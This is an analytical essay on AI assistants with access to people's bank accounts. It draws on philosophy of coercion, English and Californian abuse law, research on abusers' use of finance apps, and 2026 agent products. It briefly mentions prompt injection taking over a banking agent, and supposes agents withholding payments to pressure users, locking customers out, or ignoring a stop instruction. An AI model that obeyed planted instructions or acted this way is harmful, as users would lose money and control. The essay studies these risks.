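# AI systems with access to a person's money: when reliance becomes coercive dependence

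## Reliance, dependence, manipulation and coercion

An AI assistant with access to a person's money is a program, usually running on a large language model, that can view the person's financial accounts or act on them. Read-only access lets it view balances and transactions but not move money. Write access lets it pay bills, place orders and change account settings. An assistant that takes such actions for its user, rather than only answering questions, is an AI agent.

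Letting an AI assistant handle financial chores saves time and, for some people, prevents expensive mistakes. It also gives somebody else control over things the person cannot do without. Whoever controls the assistant might later ask for a higher fee, more personal data or consent to a loan, and the person might agree because leaving has become too hard. To judge whether that could happen, and how it would differ from ordinary use of a good tool, we first need to define "dependence" and "coercion". Sociologists and philosophers worked out much of what these terms mean before AI assistants existed, while thinking about employers and workers, lenders and borrowers, and couples.

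For example, a household gives an AI agent write access to its bank account, and the agent makes all 40 of the household's regular payments, including rent, electricity, insurance, a car loan, school meals and subscriptions. The household relies on the agent once it uses the agent regularly because the agent works. Dependence is a stronger condition. The household must need what the agent supplies and be unable to get it elsewhere without excessive expense or difficulty.

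### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relation, so calling a person or group "powerful" is incomplete without saying over whom. His central claim is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants the things that A can grant or deny. It falls as those things become easier to get elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to get them. A worker who could take another job nearby depends less on the present employer than one who would have to move house. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects and left the exact function to empirical work, so the equation can be used to compare relations but not to calculate amounts of power.

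Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. A therefore has this power even while asking for nothing, and it shows only when A demands something B would rather refuse. The demand need not concern the thing B depends on A for. In Emerson's example, a person depends on someone for love and respect, and that someone draws them into crime. A household that depends on a company to pay its bills could likewise face a demand for something else, such as access to its email.

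Each party in a relationship depends on the other, and Emerson called the difference in their dependence a power advantage. Two children who have only each other to play with have equal power. If a third child moves in nearby and befriends only one of them, the one with the new friend gains power over the other, even though the other wants company no more than before. A company with a million customers similarly has a power advantage over each household it serves, because losing one household costs it almost nothing, while the household may lose its means of paying rent on time.

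Emerson derived from the equation four ways such a relation can come back into balance. The weaker side can want the thing less or find other sources. The stronger side can come to value the relation more or lose its own alternatives, as an employer does when workers form a union. A household that must pay rent can hardly choose to want less, which leaves it to keep another way of paying or act together with other customers. Emerson separated all four from what he called cost reduction, where the weaker side changes its values so that compliance hurts less. A household that persuades itself not to mind the email request feels less discomfort but remains just as exposed to the next request.

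He offered only slight evidence, from two experiments in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less the more other groups accepted them. Applying the theory to a software company and its customers is an inference, but he invited it by including examples such as a monopoly lender and the builders who need its capital. The larger limitation is that the equation is morally neutral. It gives an electricity supplier power over its customers in the same sense as a blackmailer has power over a victim, so a theory of coercion is needed to distinguish them.

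### Threats, offers and the withdrawal of a service

Modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* breaks his definition into six conditions. In short, P coerces Q if P wants to keep Q from doing something and tells Q that P will respond with a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. Q must also believe this and hold back, at least partly to avoid the consequence. Most writers add that coercion works through threats and that offers leave people free.

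Threats can be hard to distinguish from offers because they have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but could be an offer from a pharmaceutical company selling a lifesaving drug. A proposal is a threat rather than an offer if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline, which is the situation used for comparison.

Nozick saw that there is more than one possible baseline. In his best-known case, a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one morning promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody may beat the slave at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

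Nozick's other case is closer to a company withdrawing or repricing a service. A drug supplier who has regularly sold an addict a dose for $20 will now sell it only if the addict also does a disagreeable task. In the reconstruction in Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), the supplier has no moral duty to sell the drug. Nozick still counted the proposal as a threat, because the addict prefers the usual arrangement. On this view, a party can threaten people by proposing to stop supplying something it had no duty to begin supplying.

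That seems too broad, since it would turn every price rise into a threat. According to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt therefore proposed a comparison with what would have happened had the proposer never intervened. Frankfurt accepted that refusing someone a benefit can still be a threat, but only when the proposer has the recipient "in his power". The recipient must have no other ready source, must need the benefit to avoid serious harm, and must face an unfair price. The first two conditions are close to Emerson's two variables, and Frankfurt added the third.

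In Zimmerman's example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job for very little pay. The employer may be exploiting the person if bad luck stranded them there. But if the employer has stopped anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because the person could have done better without that interference.

The company that runs the household's assistant might raise its fee from $10 to $30 a month and say that it will otherwise stop the service. Whether this is coercive depends on what the household's situation is compared with.

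| Compared with | A household that refuses is | "Pay $30 or we stop" is |
|---|---|---|
| The normal course of events, in which the service continues at $10 | Worse off | A threat |
| What the company owes, if that is only notice and the return of records, and it gives both | No worse off | An offer at a higher price |
| A world in which the household never signed up | Worse off only if it has since lost records or routines it used to have | A threat or an offer, depending on that loss |
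| A world in which the company had not obstructed moves to rivals | Worse off, if the company did obstruct them | A coercive offer |

Using the system can change how a household's position compares with never having signed up. A household that kept its own list of payments could return to its old routine next week, but one that let the list lapse five years ago cannot, so the same sentence from the company puts it in a worse position.

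The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer chose the moral baseline in a 1987 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the current standard. His test for coercion requires that the proposer indicate that refusal will leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which usually means a violation of rights, and that the recipient have no reasonable choice but to give in. The test handles ordinary commerce well. A utility that cuts off a customer for not paying does not coerce the customer, because it takes away nothing the customer is owed.

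Zimmerman thought that any such moral test gets the explanation backwards. He argued that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, so one should be able to recognise it before settling who had which rights. In an example he took from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, a donor who has funded a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and asks for something just, yet the threat seems coercive. The objection also has force for AI services, because if the law let a company stop paying a customer's bills without warning, doing so might not count as coercion under Wertheimer's test, even though the customer would be in the same trouble as if it were illegal.

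Kiener reports in *Coercion* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that the moral baseline has the advantage of explaining why coercion makes consent invalid. Defenders of morally neutral accounts often admit that they cannot explain this directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself thought several baselines useful, depending on the issue. When a customer has clicked "accept" on new terms, the issue is whether the acceptance should bind them. That is a reason to use the moral baseline here and to define coercion as getting someone to comply by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be.

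A drawback of this definition is that it leaves out a company that charges a captive customer a steep but lawful price. Many philosophers would call that exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Joan McGregor's broader view, which counts it as coercion when a stronger party takes advantage of someone who has no other options and whose life, health or security it can affect, however the imbalance arose.

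### Manipulation, and power that nobody uses

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) set out to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A coerced person, by contrast, knows what is happening. A manipulated person may lose money, but Susser and colleagues see the deeper harm as the loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for one's own reasons.

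Klenk and Hancock (2019) argued in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology erodes autonomy has to show it empirically. Proof that a financial assistant steers its users towards a particular insurer is therefore proof of influence, but separate measurements are needed to show whether those users have become less able to run their own affairs.

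The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices, without having to answer to that person's interests. Unlike coercion and manipulation, domination covers the case in which someone could do harm but so far has not. Pettit's standard example is the slave of a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave can act only with his permission and has reason to keep him in a good mood. Pettit regards this as unfreedom. Emerson had described the same unused power without judging it.

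People who think of freedom as the absence of interference reply that a threat nobody is likely to make removes little freedom. Another objection is that, on this view, domination is everywhere, since almost everyone is at the mercy of a bank or an employer. Pettit answers that power stops being arbitrary when law or contract forces its holder to respect the interests of those subject to it. A bank that must give notice, explain itself to a regulator and release deposits on demand still has considerable power over its customers, but much less freedom to use it as it likes. An assessment of an AI assistant therefore has to consider both how the company behaves today and what would stop it from changing its terms tomorrow.

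### Dependence on an AI assistant

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) applies several of these ideas to AI assistants. It distinguishes emotional dependence, where parting with an assistant is painful, from material dependence, where leaving it makes the user materially worse off. In its example, a visually impaired person decides not to register for a healthcare programme that helps people navigate cities, because an AI assistant already does this and seems likely to continue. If the developer then drops the feature, the user loses the assistant's help and may also have lost their place in the programme. On this account, the developer wrongs users, even without meaning any harm, by letting them build their lives around a product without committing to keep it going or to reduce the harm when it ends.

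The example also shows that a user's alternatives can weaken without anyone acting against them. In Emerson's terms, the user became more dependent when they did not register, long before the developer changed anything.

Manzini and colleagues argue that the relationship always involves a user, an assistant and a developer. Developers can make decisions that affect users while facing little comparable risk. The assistant has no feelings that a user's anger or loss of trust could hurt, so these reactions do not restrain it as they would a person. They conclude that developers have duties of care, which are strongest where an assistant meets essential needs. The argument is theoretical and not based on a study of users. Five of the paper's six authors had Google affiliations, which makes the call for heavier duties on developers a little more striking.

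Not every loss of independence calls for concern. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide autonomy into competence, the ability to make sound decisions, and authenticity, acting on values that are really one's own. Both can vary from one area of life to another. They argue that a programmer who gradually loses the ability to write code unaided may have lost nothing that matters if the programmer and the AI together now produce better code than the programmer once did alone. People often give up autonomy in one task to gain more of it in pursuing their larger goals. They consider the loss much more serious when it affects a person's decisions and values.

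For the household's 40 payments, this means that its members can forget which day the water bill is due without harm, but not lose the ability to decide which bill to postpone when money runs short, because that decision reflects what the household cares about.

But the programmer comes out ahead only while the AI tool remains available on tolerable terms. Trading small abilities for larger ones can be sensible at the time and still leave someone vulnerable later if the other party can change the terms.

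### Coercive dependence, and who might be to blame

"Coercive dependence" is not a settled term in philosophy, law or AI research. A workable definition is dependence that another party uses, or could use at will, to impose terms the person would refuse if free to leave. The words "could use at will" reflect Pettit's position and are contestable, because they make the term apply before anyone has demanded anything. They also exclude some monopolies, since a supplier whose terms the law fixes cannot impose new ones at will. The definition is broader than coercion because it includes lawful but punishing prices, which Wertheimer's test does not count as coercive.

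This description doesn't specify who put the person in this position or who is taking advantage of it. The AI system itself might produce a threat, or it might withhold a payment without being told to. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only a person or a group can coerce, so it is doubtful whether software can coerce in the strict sense. A user who reads a credible threat faces the same decision either way, and responsibility then falls to the people who built and deployed the system.

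A company can create coercive dependence through its prices, its exit terms and what it tells the assistant to recommend, even if the assistant works exactly as designed. A third person can also create it when the assistant works properly and the company has done nothing wrong. For example, a husband who holds the only password can have the assistant stop his wife's phone payments, which may form part of what English law calls controlling behaviour. These problems need mostly different remedies. Better training of the model would not stop the husband, and a model that acts against its instructions could still do so if exit fees were banned.

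### The 40 payments, four ways

Suppose first that the household's agent is useful and easy to leave. It sets up all 40 payments as ordinary standing orders at the household's own bank, where anyone in the family can see them, and they keep running if the family cancels the agent. This is reliance. The family may use the agent for years, forget every due date and be annoyed if it disappeared, but the company would still have almost no power over them, because they would cancel if it tripled the price.

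The household's position changes if the service stays just as good but the payments go out from an account the company holds and the payee details are in a format no rival can read. Leaving would then mean setting up 40 payments again by hand, with a real chance of missing the rent. The household is now materially dependent in the sense of Manzini and colleagues. If it would like to leave but stays because of the switching costs (the money, time and risk that a move involves), it is also locked in, although nobody has threatened or deceived it. Whether this is already coercive dependence depends on the terms that bind the company. A fixed price, a long notice period and a duty to hand over the records in usable form would prevent the company from exploiting the household's position at will. If the contract instead lets the company change any term on a week's notice, the definition applies,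 even though the company has so far behaved perfectly well. The classification is better read as a description of the household's position than as an accusation against the company.

In another version, leaving is easy again, but the company has arranged for the agent to steer the household's choices. When the car insurance comes up for renewal, the agent recommends an insurer that pays the company a commission. It presents this policy as the preselected choice late in the evening, because past behaviour suggests that the household approves preselected choices when tired. The household does not know about the commission or why the agent chose that time. This is manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because the influence is hidden and exploits a weakness. It does not require dependence. Being able to leave easily does little to protect the household, which sees no reason to leave.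 If the agent had disclosed the commission and shown two cheaper policies beside the first, a bad choice would have been the household's own. If the agent had recommended the more expensive policy by mistake, the household would have lost the same money without being manipulated.

Finally, the company tells the household on a Thursday that it must accept a new fee by the next day, or the company will not make the mortgage payment due on Monday and will keep the list of payees locked. This is coercion because it meets both parts of Wertheimer's test. Refusing would leave the household worse off than it is entitled to be, since the money belongs to the household and the company had agreed to make the payment, and the household has no reasonable way to rebuild the arrangement over a weekend. If the company instead gave sixty days' notice and handed over the full list, it would only be ending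 its service, which it may do. If the household could pay the mortgage from its banking app in two minutes, the threat would be just as wrongful but not coercive, because the household could reasonably refuse.

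## Economic abuse and undue influence between people

Police and courts already deal with people who use money to control someone else, usually a partner or a relative. England and Wales made such control a crime in 2015. California has a detailed test for whether someone has used another person's trust or weakness to get their property. Lawmakers wrote both laws for people, so applying them to an AI assistant means checking each element separately. Some elements fit the company behind the assistant better than the software.

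### The English offence

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes it an offence to behave repeatedly or continuously towards another person in a controlling or coercive way. The two must be "personally connected", which covers current and former spouses and partners, relatives, and people who have a child in common. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the offender must know, or ought to know, that it will. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. Because such alarm or distress is enough, prosecutors can prove the offence without any violence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

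The section does not define "controlling" or "coercive", but police and prosecutors must take into account the Home Office's official guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023). Its examples include pressing someone into debt, controlling their bank accounts or benefit payments, demanding their passwords and monitoring them through smart devices. Losing access to a joint account can count as a serious effect. The guidance warns officers that each act may look harmless by itself.

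In one of its case studies, Ewa often needs a wheelchair after a car accident and relies on her partner Piotr to collect her medication. When he is unhappy with the housework, he refuses to collect the medication, and sometimes he takes the wheelchair to work. Eventually he offers to help with her care if she has sex with him, and she feels she has no choice. Piotr exploits a dependence that her injury increased. As in Emerson's example, his demand is unrelated to what she needs from him.

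### Economic abuse and the case of DP v EP

The *Domestic Abuse Act 2021* added economic abuse to the legal definition of domestic abuse, which applies to personally connected people aged 16 or over. Charles Russell Speechlys' *The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 in Action* describes economic abuse as any behaviour that has a substantial adverse effect on someone's ability to acquire, use or keep money or property, or to obtain goods or services, and a single incident can be enough. The charity Surviving Economic Abuse says that economic abuse is not always a crime in itself, although police may treat it as a form of controlling behaviour.

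This definition depends on the effect of the behaviour and mentions neither threats nor intent, so it is broader than coercive dependence. For example, a husband who secretly empties his wife's savings account abuses her economically even if she could leave him tomorrow.

In *Seen yet sidelined*, Sharp-Jeffs, Royal and Gibson (2023) examined 810 media-reported successful prosecutions for controlling or coercive behaviour and found at least one form of economic abuse in 64% of them. Victims had generally not gone to the police about money, and some recognised the economic abuse only later. Courts ordered compensation in only 2% of the cases that involved economic abuse. The sample contains only convictions that journalists chose to cover, and the researchers suspect that only the strongest cases get that far, so the 64% does not show how common economic abuse is among couples.

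The divorce case *DP v EP* is closer to the situation of someone who hands their finances to an assistant. The husband, a builder, was functionally illiterate throughout the marriage and, according to Deans Court Chambers' *Economic Abuse in Financial Remedy Proceedings*, trusted his wife, a property consultant, to manage their joint finances. After they separated, he accused her of diverting assets. Her defence, according to Stowe Family Law's *February Case Law Update*, was that he had emotionally abused her, that she had long considered the marriage over, and that the couple had managed their finances independently.

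In *DP v EP* (2023), the judge found that a wife had economically abused her husband and that this counted as "conduct", one of the factors a court weighs when it divides a couple's property. Financial Remedies Journal's summary of the case puts the couple's capital at £1.46 million. Sharp (2026), in *Do the legal impacts of economic abuse remain widely misunderstood*, notes that the quantifiable sums she had siphoned off came to almost £200,000.

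That finding did not rest on a threat. The husband needed somebody to read and handle the paperwork, which gave his wife the opportunity to move money without his noticing. His case is one of exploited reliance rather than coercive dependence, since nobody presented him with terms he could have refused. Someone who gives an AI agent write access and never opens a bank statement is in a similar position by choice.

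*DP v EP* provides limited legal support on its own. Sharp, a barrister, knew of no other reported case specifically about economic abuse since the 2021 Act. But courts have also begun to penalise controlling behaviour when they can't precisely quantify the financial loss. Bryden and Wallace (2026) report in *The cost of conduct* that the High Court did this in *LP v MP* (2025), cutting a wife's award by 40% for coercive and controlling behaviour. A person who has lost control of their accounts may also struggle to quantify the harm.

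### Whether an assistant could commit the offence

Suppose an assistant repeatedly holds back a household's payments until its members accept new terms. The table compares the assistant, the company that runs it and a partner who controls the account.

| Element of section 76 | The assistant | The company | A controlling partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Personal connection to the victim | No | No | Yes |
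| Repeated or continuous behaviour | Its actions could fit | Yes | Yes |
| Serious effect on the victim | Its actions could cause one | Possible | Possible |
| Knew or ought to have known | Doubtful | Possible | Possible |

The requirement of a personal connection excludes the company as well as the software, because the statutory list of relationships does not include service providers. This is true even if a customer talks to an assistant every day and feels attached to it. If the company mistreated its customers, it would have to answer for that under other laws.

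The role of intent is less clear. The Home Office guidance describes the offence as an "intentional pattern" of behaviour, but the Act requires only that the offender knew or ought to have known its effect, judged by what a reasonable person with the same information would know. *Economic Abuse as 'Conduct'*, in the Financial Remedies Journal, describes an earlier dispute over a marital agreement in which both sides agreed that whether the husband's behaviour was coercive and controlling was an objective question and that his intentions were irrelevant. Their agreement in a civil case does not settle how a criminal court would decide.

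An objective standard would be easier to apply to AI, because nobody would have to establish whether a language model can intend anything. It would also be demanding for a company that holds years of a customer's transactions. If the rent went unpaid each time the assistant locked the account, a reasonable person with those records would expect another lock to cause the customer serious trouble.

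Someone who believed they were acting in the victim's best interests also has a defence, provided their behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. By the same reasoning, it is easy to defend an assistant that delays a transfer to a suspected fraudster, but not one that blocks all of a customer's spending to cure a shopping habit.

### California's test for undue influence

California's rule does not require a family tie. It grew out of a project by San Francisco's superior court. *Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010) describes the project. At the time, the state's Probate Code used the term "undue influence" for wills and gifts without defining it. The project compared legal writing on undue influence with social services writing on "coercive persuasion" and found four common features: the victim's characteristics, the influencer's power, the tactics used and an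 unfair outcome. *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) traces the definition that took effect in 2014 to this work.

The current text of FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an inequitable result. A court must consider all four factors the code lists.

**Vulnerability of the victim.** Evidence can include age, illness, emotional distress, isolation and "dependency", as well as whether the influencer knew or should have known of the vulnerability. A finance assistant could have access to much of this evidence. Engadget's *ChatGPT will offer personalized financial advice (if you connect your bank account)* reports that ChatGPT's finance feature can read a user's balances, transactions, investments and debts. A funeral bill followed by a run of overdraft fees would suggest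 that the user is bereaved and short of money. It is doubtful that software can "know" this in the legal sense, but a company whose system had identified a customer as recently bereaved and adjusted its sales pitch accordingly could hardly deny that it should have known.

One factor is the influencer's apparent authority, and the statute's examples include fiduciaries, care providers, lawyers, spiritual advisers and experts. Because the authority need only be apparent, an assistant with no licence to give financial advice could still have it. A customer whose assistant has found real savings for two years has good reason to defer to it, so this factor is likely to grow stronger as assistants improve. This factor does not count against an adviser who gives honest advice, because all four factors must be weighed together.

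The actions or tactics considered under the Californian test include controlling the necessities of life or access to information, using affection or intimidation, acting in haste or secrecy, and making changes at inappropriate times. In the examples of the household with 40 payments, the company that demanded a new fee by Friday used haste and controlled a necessity. The company that had its agent recommend an insurer that paid commission, late in the evening, used secrecy and bad timing. Because the list includes hidden tactics as well as intimidation, the test can cover manipulation that involves no threat.

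To judge whether a result is equitable, a court can compare what the victim gave up with the value of the services received, and with what the victim previously intended or usually did. If an assistant's fee rises from $10 to $30 and rivals charge about the same, the result looks fair. It looks worse if a cautious saver of 70 suddenly moves everything into a risky fund run by the assistant's owner. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence, so high prices would not be enough to find a company guilty of it.

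An assistant could therefore supply evidence on all four factors, but the defendant would have to be someone else. Dolan Law Firm, which represents victims of elder abuse in California, explains that a "person or entity" commits financial elder abuse by taking property through undue influence if it knew or should have known that its conduct was likely to be harmful. "Entity" includes the company, and the claimant does not have to prove that the company or its software intended harm.

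This form of liability protects only elders and dependent adults. FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code* extends the same definition of undue influence to probate matters, but Quinn and Heisler note that contract disputes still use one from 1872. A healthy 40-year-old who accepts an assistant's new terms under pressure would probably have to rely on the 1872 definition.

### When a partner controls the assistant

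When a husband uses the assistant to control his wife, these difficulties about personhood and personal connection don't arise, because he is the offender and the assistant is only his means. In *Paying the Price*, Bellini (2023) studied how abusers already use ordinary technology this way. She reviewed the records of 158 survivors of intimate partner violence who had gone to a New York clinic for help with technology abuse between 2018 and 2022. She also interviewed 16 professionals who work with survivors, including family lawyers, financial planners and customer support agents.

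Much of the abuse required little technical skill. Some abusers held every account in their own name, and one survivor said she was "invisible to the banks". Others changed passwords, cancelled grocery orders or bought things from the survivor's own shopping account, and these purchases looked authorised to customer service staff. One woman who could not work had access to money only as an authorised user of her ex-husband's credit account. He repeatedly threatened to remove her if she upset him. Like the drug supplier in Nozick's example, he was threatening to withdraw something she had come to rely on.

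Bellini identified four motives: to exploit, monitor, restrict access to or sabotage a survivor's finances. Attempts to restrict access were the most common in her classification, and the professionals told her that abusers often presented these as care, for example by offering to deal with a bill so the partner needn't worry. A considerate spouse might make the same offer, and the makers of a finance assistant promise the same help. An observer could tell these cases apart only by finding out whether the partner can still see the bill, object to how it is handled and take the job back.

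The study's unrepresentative sample consisted mostly of English-speaking women who had separated from their abusers and were already receiving help. Bellini also relied on professionals, not abusers, to infer abusers' motives. The study shows which methods abusers use, but not how common those methods are among couples in general.

In *The Digital-Safety Risks of Financial Technologies for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Bellini, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how well 13 banking apps and 17 payment apps resist such methods. They acted as an abuser who knows the victim's routines and passwords and uses only the apps' normal screens. Several apps did not notify the user when someone changed the fingerprint or face login, and several let a person reopen the app without logging in again. The researchers think similar risks apply to carers and to adult children with access to a parent's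 phone. Banks design security mostly to keep strangers out, so it offers little protection against someone who already has access.

Victims can also have trouble getting the problem recognised. *Shortchanged* (Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used keywords, language models and human reviewers to search 2.7 million complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, and found 464 about abuse by partners and others close to the complainant. Only one complainant called it "financial abuse". In 186 complaints the abuser had opened an account in the victim's name, and in 141 the abuser had neglected a financial duty, such as paying child support. Only four were about being shut out of an account. The researchers caution against treating the counts as proportions, so they don't show that lockouts are rare, but they suggest that an abuser can do a great deal of harm without one.

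These cases date from before people could connect a general-purpose chatbot to their bank accounts. In 2026 Bellini, by then at New York University, warned in NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts* that linked accounts let ChatGPT build revealing profiles, and that joint or custodial accounts can expose the finances of a spouse or child who never consented. Limiting the assistant to read-only access does not prevent this exposure.

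The survivors in Bellini's study described partners who followed their spending closely, and some survivors had begun paying in cash to avoid being tracked. An assistant could make this surveillance much easier. Instead of reading through a year of transactions, a husband could ask which evenings his wife had taken a taxi, or whether she had started paying a solicitor. The assistant would treat either as a simple budgeting question.

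With write access, he could go further and tell the agent to stop paying for her phone, send her a fixed allowance and decline everything else. He would give the instruction once, and the agent would carry it out every month. Section 76 requires repeated or continuous behaviour, but a court might well find that he meets this requirement by leaving the instruction running while knowing its effects. The agent would have no obvious reason to refuse, because families cancel phone contracts and set budgets all the time.

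One remedy would be to ask every adult on a joint account for consent before linking it, and to let each of them see and suspend the agent's instructions. Another would be to notify both partners of any change, although these alerts could help an abuser. Some abusers in Bellini's study triggered floods of security alerts to frighten survivors, and a violent partner who is alerted that a woman has downloaded her statements could guess that she is preparing to leave. A safer design would let her get her own records without his permission or knowledge.

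The same technology could have helped the husband in *DP v EP*. An assistant that read the bank statements aloud and pointed out unexplained transfers would have let him check what his wife was doing. In Emerson's terms, this would have reduced his dependence on her. Whether an assistant strengthens or weakens an abuser's position depends largely on who controls the login.

### How far the comparison goes

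One objection is that abuse within a family differs too much from a commercial service to be a useful guide. Abusive partners may share a home and children with their victims, and just over half of the prosecutions that Sharp-Jeffs and colleagues examined were linked to a physical assault. According to the Home Office guidance, separation itself can be dangerous. A customer who cancels a subscription faces no comparable danger, and the company usually wants the customer's money more than power over their life.

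This is a good reason not to use domestic cases to infer how common or severe commercial abuse is, but it is a weaker objection to comparing how the dependence works. The English offence does not require violence, and the decision in *DP v EP* depended on one person's trust and inability to check what another was doing with the money. California's test already covers lawyers, carers and financial advisers, and it draws on features found across different kinds of relationship.

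Of Bellini's four motives, exploitation and monitoring carry over to companies, since a company can profit both from a customer's money and from detailed knowledge of how they spend it. Sabotage mostly does not. An abuser may ruin a partner's credit score out of spite, or to stop them renting a flat, but a company gains little from a bankrupt customer. Restriction carries over in part. A company has no interest in stopping a customer from buying groceries, but it may want to stop them from taking their records to a rival.

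## What AI assistants can do with bank accounts in 2026

A company, a thief or a controlling partner can use an AI assistant against someone only to the extent that the assistant can access that person's money and records. In late 2026, people in the United States can let an AI system read their accounts, make purchases that they approve one at a time, or trade with money they have set aside. Some also give an agent their bank password, often against the bank's rules.

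### Reading accounts: ChatGPT's finance feature

In May 2026 OpenAI began a preview that let some ChatGPT users link their financial accounts. According to Quartz, the preview was open only to US subscribers paying $100 a month, and the link runs through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or move money. It can list a user's subscriptions and upcoming bills or work out whether their spending has risen.

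Users can disconnect an account in the settings menu, and OpenAI then deletes the imported data within 30 days. They can review or erase what ChatGPT has remembered about their finances on a separate page, so someone who wants to remove everything should check both places. An assistant's memory can also give users a reason not to switch to a rival.

Because the feature cannot make payments, a user is most likely to lose money by following bad advice. In CBS News' *Banks raise concerns as consumers give AI access to financial accounts*, Mical Jeanlys-White, founder of WealthMore, says that AI tools have no liability and no fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty to act loyally in a client's interest. A user who sells a fund on ChatGPT's suggestion and regrets it will probably bear the loss.

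Other companies have also chosen read-only access. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* describes such a feature for Google's Gemini and a similar tool that Anthropic launched in November. But this limit may be temporary. Plaid's chief executive, Zach Perret, told Bloomberg that "what we launch with is not what we'll end with".

### Paying with approval: ChatGPT Wallet

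On 13 November 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, make purchases. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that a user adds a credit or debit card once and then asks an agent to help with a purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint. Wallet then charges the card and creates a record of the purchase. It uses a payment token in place of the card number, security code and expiry date.

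OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, written for an earlier checkout system, limits such a token to a single use, a maximum amount and an expiry date. The merchant remains responsible for refunds. Wallet is a different product and may set different limits.

A user can stop any Wallet purchase by not approving it. OpenAI says that the card's usual protections for eligible disputes still apply after a purchase. These should help a customer whose goods never arrive, but they may help less if the customer approved the wrong hotel, since the fingerprint check is good evidence that the customer agreed to the booking.

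Approval also protects people only if they read what they are approving. A household that had to confirm each of its 40 regular payments would probably soon tap "yes" out of habit. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. OpenAI already plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. Advance approval would save the household many confirmations, but it would also remove a chance to notice mistakes before each purchase.

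PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay, lets users cap an agent's purchases at $100 or require a notification before each one. PayBox can carry out a transaction without MoonPay's permission (Fortune, July 2026). In Emerson's terms, this leaves MoonPay with less to withhold from the user, although MoonPay is presumably also less able to stop a bad payment.

### Trading with separate money: Robinhood

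The brokerage app Robinhood launched agentic trading and an agentic credit card in May 2026. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood's agentic accounts keep the money an agent can use separate from the customer's other money. Customers can set firm spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. Robinhood's terms make the user responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

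Suppose a customer with $20,000 in savings moves $500 into such an account. If the agent trades badly without borrowing, the customer can lose at most $500. The off switch stops new orders but does not reverse completed trades, and the customer has to notice the problem before using it. The separate account protects the other $19,500 even if the customer doesn't notice.

### Logging in with the customer's password

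An agent that has the customer's password has no such limit. This became pressing for banks after Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in the autumn of 2026. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that a bank's systems cannot distinguish such an agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate record of what it did. At the conference American Banker covered, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, said it had taken him roughly ten minutes to make agents that worked. He did not expect Truist to be able to tell their actions apart from his own.

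The agent can therefore see the same statements and make the same payments as the customer. It may also be able to change the customer's password or contact details if the bank allows this online and doesn't require a further check that the agent cannot pass. The agent could then lock the customer out, either by mistake or because someone else had taken control of it. Fraudsters can try to take control through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

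Banks handle human helpers more carefully than AI agents. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, requires each helper to have their own username and password. The owner can let some helpers view an account and others make transactions, and the bank can remove one helper without changing the owner's login. An AI agent that uses the owner's login has no separate access to remove. The owner can tell it to stop, but it may not obey, so the surest way to stop it is to change the password.

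Some ways to connect an agent are safer than sharing a password. In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, cites American Express's authorised connection to Muse, which customers can limit and revoke. He supports agents that act for users, but considers full write access through a customer's password a different category of risk.

### The reports of October 2026

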